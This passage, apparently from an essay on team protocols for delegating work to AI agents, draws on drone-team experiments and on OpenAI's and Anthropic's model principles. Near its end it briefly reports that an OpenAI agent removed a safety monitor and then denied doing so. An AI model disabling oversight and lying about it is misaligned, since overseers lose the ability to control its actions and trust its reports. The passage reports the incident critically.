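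In the earlier calculation, delegating with an approval step gained the team about 4.6 hours on average, but that figure did not account for unforeseen events. The gain disappears if such an event causes a 90-hour loss in about 5 percent of runs. A fixed protocol is therefore safer for a table that nobody else changes than for one that a busy shop updates all night.

### Drone teams that practiced with disruptions

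Some of the most relevant experiments took place in a simulated ground station for a drone. Three people work together to photograph targets. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls the drone's altitude and speed, and the photographer sets the camera. For each target, they exchange messages in a fixed order:

1. Information: the navigator tells the pilot where the target is and which limits apply on the way.
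2. Negotiation: the pilot and the photographer agree on an altitude and speed that suit the camera settings.
3. Feedback: the photographer takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good enough to move on.

*Training adaptive teams* (2010) compares three ways of preparing 26 teams for this work. Some teams received procedural training, the traditional approach. In others, members learned each other's roles (cross-training). In the rest, the researchers constrained how members interacted so that they had to find new ways to coordinate. For example, the researchers might cut the link between two members, who would then have to send messages through the third. Each team flew nine missions, three of which tested how well it adapted to new situations.

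Teams that trained with disruptions did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. Cross-trained teams had the highest average in one test and learned the most about how the team worked together. Procedural training produced the least adaptive teams.

*Knowledge training versus process training* (Gorman, Cooke and colleagues, 2007), an earlier report on the same experiment, describes the procedural training as enforcing a rigid coordination process. When the researchers tested the teams again eight to eleven weeks after training, the procedurally trained teams did significantly worse in one of the missions. Teams that had trained with disruptions did better when the workload was high.

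These results suggest that people who have only ever practiced the normal order of steps are badly prepared when it breaks down, though with only eight or nine teams per method, the finding is not firm. The results are not evidence against having a fixed order, because the experiment compared ways of training, not teams with and without a protocol, and every team still had to get the same information to the same people.

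A related experiment varied team membership instead of training. After a first session, some teams returned with the same members and others with new combinations. *Team coordination dynamics* (2010) found that the reshuffled teams adapted better to "roadblocks", unexpected changes in the task. New combinations of people were slower in Weber and Camerer's merger experiment, but those participants depended on private names for pictures, whereas a new navigator in the drone task has the same job as the previous one. Clear roles may let a team change its members without losing much, and people who have seen more than one way of working may cope better with surprises.

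### Rigid teams with a software pilot

Researchers later used the same simulator to study teams of people and software. The software pilot was built on ACT-R, a system for modeling human thinking, and had a limited command of English. The experiments are dated because the pilot was not a language model, but they are still useful because they measured how an agent's usual behavior affects its human teammates.

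One experiment had ten teams with each of three kinds of pilot, and every team flew five 40-minute missions.

| Pilot | Coordination | Overall performance and roadblocks overcome | Efficiency at each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Rigid | Lower | Lowest |
| Randomly chosen participant | Unstable | Lower | Middle |
| Expert with a coordination script | Moderately stable | Highest | Highest |

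The researchers measured rigidity with a statistic called determinism. They divided each mission into minutes, noted who sent a message in each, and looked for pairs of minutes with the same senders. Determinism is the share of these matching pairs that belong to a longer repeated sequence. If *P*(*l*) is the number of repeated sequences that last *l* minutes, and two minutes is the shortest that counts as a sequence, then

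determinism = (sum of *l* × *P*(*l*) for *l* ≥ 2) / (sum of *l* × *P*(*l*) for *l* ≥ 1).

Suppose the navigator, the pilot and the photographer write one message each minute, in that order, and repeat the sequence once, for six minutes in total. Minute 1 matches minute 4, 2 matches 5, and 3 matches 6. These three matches form one unbroken sequence, so determinism is 100 percent. If the order is instead navigator, pilot, photographer, pilot, navigator, photographer, there are still three matching pairs, but none directly follows another, so determinism is zero.

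Determinism can be high even when a team communicates poorly, because silence also counts as repetition. In one team with the software pilot, the repetition came largely from stretches when all three members were silent. Determinism was 52 percent in that team, 47 percent in an example team with the expert and 34 percent in one with an ordinary participant. The first two values are too close for determinism to be a sensible target for real teams.

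The comparison also cannot show why the expert's teams did best. The expert was far more skilled than the other pilots and had a script for sharing and requesting information at the right time, and either could explain the result. But the script was itself a kind of protocol, so following one evidently does not have to make a team rigid.

People's expectations also seem to affect how rigidly a team coordinates. In an earlier experiment, researchers told some teams that their pilot was a computer, although an ordinary participant was flying. These teams liked the pilot more and reported less work, but they planned less, took longer to deal with targets and coordinated more rigidly than teams that knew the pilot was a person. A modern agent with excellent English might still end up in a rigid team if its colleagues expect little of it.

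A follow-up by Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, helps to distinguish following a script from communicating well. In all 30 teams, the pilot was a researcher posing as a software agent. For ten of them, the pilot waited 20 seconds instead of 60 before sharing and requesting information during one training mission. These teams' training slides also encouraged them to pass on essential information. In later missions, their members volunteered more of the information their colleagues needed and were more efficient at each target than teams with ordinary training.

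They also overcame more agent failures, such as the pilot misunderstanding a message. The researchers had expected the training to help with equipment failures, but it made no clear difference there. This result deserves some caution because the benefit wasn't the one predicted and each group had only ten teams. Another ten teams learned beforehand that the agent was prone to mistakes. By the end they trusted it more than the other teams did, according to a single survey question, but they performed no better than those with ordinary training.

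An agent's timing plausibly influences people's behavior today as well. In the field study of "Team Agent", colleagues stopped answering requests for help once the agent had replied. A records agent that only answers questions might likewise teach its team to wait for questions, and then nobody would think to mention that the online shop updates the table at night.

### What fixed plays leave out

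Research on Miller and Parasuraman's playbook approach examined flexibility for the person giving orders. In experiments that Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues published in 2005, people directed a group of simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. Depending on the version of the controls, they could steer individual robots from point to point, call automated plays such as patrolling the border, or do both. People did better when they could do both than when they could do only one.

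A play saves effort as long as it fits the situation. When it almost fits, a person who can steer one robot by hand can keep the rest of the play. Similarly, the records team would benefit on Thursday morning if it could run the "exact matches" play on 370 pairs and sort out the other 30 by hand.

Having both options also gives people more to manage. Peter Squire and Parasuraman measured part of this burden in 2010, with people who supervised four or eight robots in the same kind of game. Participants took longer to act when they switched tasks than when they repeated one, and this delay was longer when the robots were more automated. The number of robots did not affect the delay. So a person who suddenly has to take over the 30 records will need time to become familiar with them, even if the agent has handled everything else. A protocol that relies on such a takeover should leave more than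 ten minutes for it.

These experiments involved one person and a set of robots that carried out each command as given. They do not show whether flexible delegation helps a team whose members have to keep track of what someone else has told the agent to do. A supervisor who changes a play halfway through knows about the change, but the colleagues preparing the migration might not.

### Rules and judgment in the principles for AI models

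A team that allows flexibility in its protocol also has to decide how much to rely on the agent's judgment. AI companies face the same choice when they write general principles for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

Both companies give good reasons for firm rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says rules offer transparency and predictability from the outset and make violations easier to identify. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that a public rule lets people tell whether a surprising behavior is a mistake or intended. Rules also give OpenAI's staff a shared vocabulary for discussing changes.

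OpenAI also argues that some rules make up for limited intelligence and become less necessary as models improve. Other rules make up for limited context, because a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. Even a brilliant agent can't work out from a table that the owner is on a plane or that the plumber wants two accounts, so a team with a better model will still need a rule about when the agent should ask.

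The main argument against relying on rules is that nobody can write one for every case. Anthropic wants its models to apply broad principles in new situations rather than follow specific rules mechanically, so it explains its reasons to them. According to The Decoder, the company gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can backfire. A model that learns this rule might come to care more about following procedure than about helping. Anthropic keeps rigid rules for a few absolute prohibitions, called "hard constraints".

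OpenAI's structure in March was broadly similar. It had a fairly small set of hard rules that users and developers could not override, and a larger set of defaults that they could. Some defaults, such as tone, could change when the context suggested it. Others, such as truthfulness, changed only if someone explicitly asked. OpenAI compared the arrangement to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to fill the gaps.

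The October 2026 Model Spec gives judgment more prominence. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are becoming smarter and taking more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. An agent that works through a database overnight is more likely to encounter such situations than one that spends two minutes answering a question.

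The change is smaller than it may sound. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain as defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He also criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them poor guides to hard cases.

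The new version also limits how the model may use its judgment. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases people did not anticipate, but that one that privately decides what they "really" want takes the decision away from them. The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made.

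Under that principle, the agent should notice on Thursday morning that the owner probably wouldn't want to lose 30 new orders, so it should hold those records back and tell someone. It should not merge the orders into the customers' other accounts on the assumption that she would want that too. She can still decide what to do with records that are held back, but a merge might put the plumber's business purchases on his private account.

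The guidance on controlling side effects, which includes avoiding irreversible actions, has moved from a level that users cannot override to one that they can. This may matter to teams that rely on an agent's built-in caution. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he mentions that Claude Opus judged that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

These documents describe only how the companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. Constantin also notes that, a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Judgment is harder to check than obedience even when an agent is honest, because a reviewer cannot simply compare the action with a rule. If the agent also misreports its actions, the reviewer has little evidence except the log.

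### Four ways to let a protocol bend

A team can build some flexibility into its protocol in advance. The table shows how four designs might handle the 30 records with new orders.

| Design | What happens on Thursday morning | What colleagues can no longer foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Small mandatory core | The agent deletes the other 370 records and chooses how to deal with the 30 | Which solution it chooses |
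| Declared exceptions | The agent deletes 370 records, leaves the 30 and reports them | How many duplicates will remain at noon |
| Right to leave the protocol with notice | The agent announces that it will not follow the list for the 30, and what it will do instead | When it will depart from the protocol, and over what |
| Practice with disruptions | The owner's deputy recognizes the problem from a rehearsal and decides | What the people who took part will do out of habit |

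A small mandatory core contains only the rules the agent must always follow and leaves the rest as defaults. Here, the core might require the agent to delete only approved records, report every deletion and stop when anyone on the team tells it to. The order of the work, the batch size and even the deadline could change. The team would know that no unlisted record will be deleted, but not whether the agent will hold back the 30 or copy their orders elsewhere and delete them, since the rules allow both. The value of a core therefore depends on which rules it includes. CHAP also has a small core, but its seven mandatory methods concern membership, tasks and the log, so they wouldn't determine what the agent does with the 30.

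Declared exceptions give up the least predictability, but they cover only events that someone has foreseen. The team could write, "If a record has changed since the owner approved the list, leave it alone and report it." The database can check this by comparing the time of the change with the time of approval, so the exception works even if the agent notices nothing unusual. But an exception for changed addresses would not have covered new orders. Teams may be tempted to add an exception after every mishap, but five exceptions that may each apply or not produce 32 cases, some of which will conflict. *HANDBOOK.md* found that agents already struggle with long rulebooks.

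A broad exception such as "any change" avoids much of this, but it will sometimes stop work for no good reason. If a nightly program updates the date on every record, the agent will leave all 400 alone. The colleagues preparing the migration would know which rule the agent had followed, but the duplicates would still be in the table.

Allowing an agent to depart from the protocol if it gives notice provides for events that nobody has foreseen. Similarly, each driver in Klein and colleagues' convoy has to signal before dropping out. A useful notice would state which rule the agent is setting aside, for which records, what it will do instead and until when. The agent would still follow the rest of the protocol.

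It matters a great deal whether an agent departs from the protocol by doing less or by doing more. Suppose an unforeseen event occurs in 2 of every 100 runs, and stopping in time reduces the loss from 90 hours to 3. Allowing the agent to stop then saves 174 hours per 100 runs. If each unnecessary stop also loses 3 hours, it would take 58 of them to cancel that saving. But if the agent may also do more than the protocol allows, and a mistaken departure causes 90 hours of damage, two such mistakes would more than cancel it. An agent should therefore be free to do less than the protocol requires as soon as it has given notice, but should need a person's explicit consent to do more.

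This right only helps if the agent realizes that something is wrong. The HiL-Bench results suggest that some agents seldom do, and an agent that never looks at the order table would delete the 30 records without noticing a problem. If the agent departed from the protocol often, people would stop reading the notices, much as they stop reading permission prompts. A team that receives a notice every week should probably rewrite the rule that the agent keeps departing from.

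Practicing with disruptions prepares people for surprises without changing the written rules. The team could work on a copy of the table while a colleague changes some records after approval, cuts the agent's connection halfway through and declares the owner unreachable. The team might discover that the owner's deputy has never received permission to approve a list, which is much easier to fix during practice than three hours before the migration.

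The evidence for this comes from teams of people, chiefly the drone experiments. Research on emergency medical teams also fits, since high-performing teams moved more often between orderly and disorderly phases of coordination, and in the disorderly phases combined standard behaviors with speaking up and watching what was going on. An AI agent may learn nothing from a rehearsal unless someone saves the lessons in its instructions or memory. The people will learn, but a colleague who joins later won't know what they learned. Rehearsals can create the same kind of private understanding that slowed Weber and Camerer's merged groups, so a team should repeat them when its members or its agent change.

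If the records team has time for only one of these measures, it should probably choose the exception for any changed record, because the database can enforce it and its errors would keep too many records rather than too few. The right to stop with notice would take little effort to add. Having some provision of this kind is better than having none because people adjust routines as they perform them, as Feldman and Pentland observed. If the protocol offers no legitimate way to save the 30 orders, a helpful colleague may well log in with an administrator's password and save them anyway, and nobody else will know that the list has changed.
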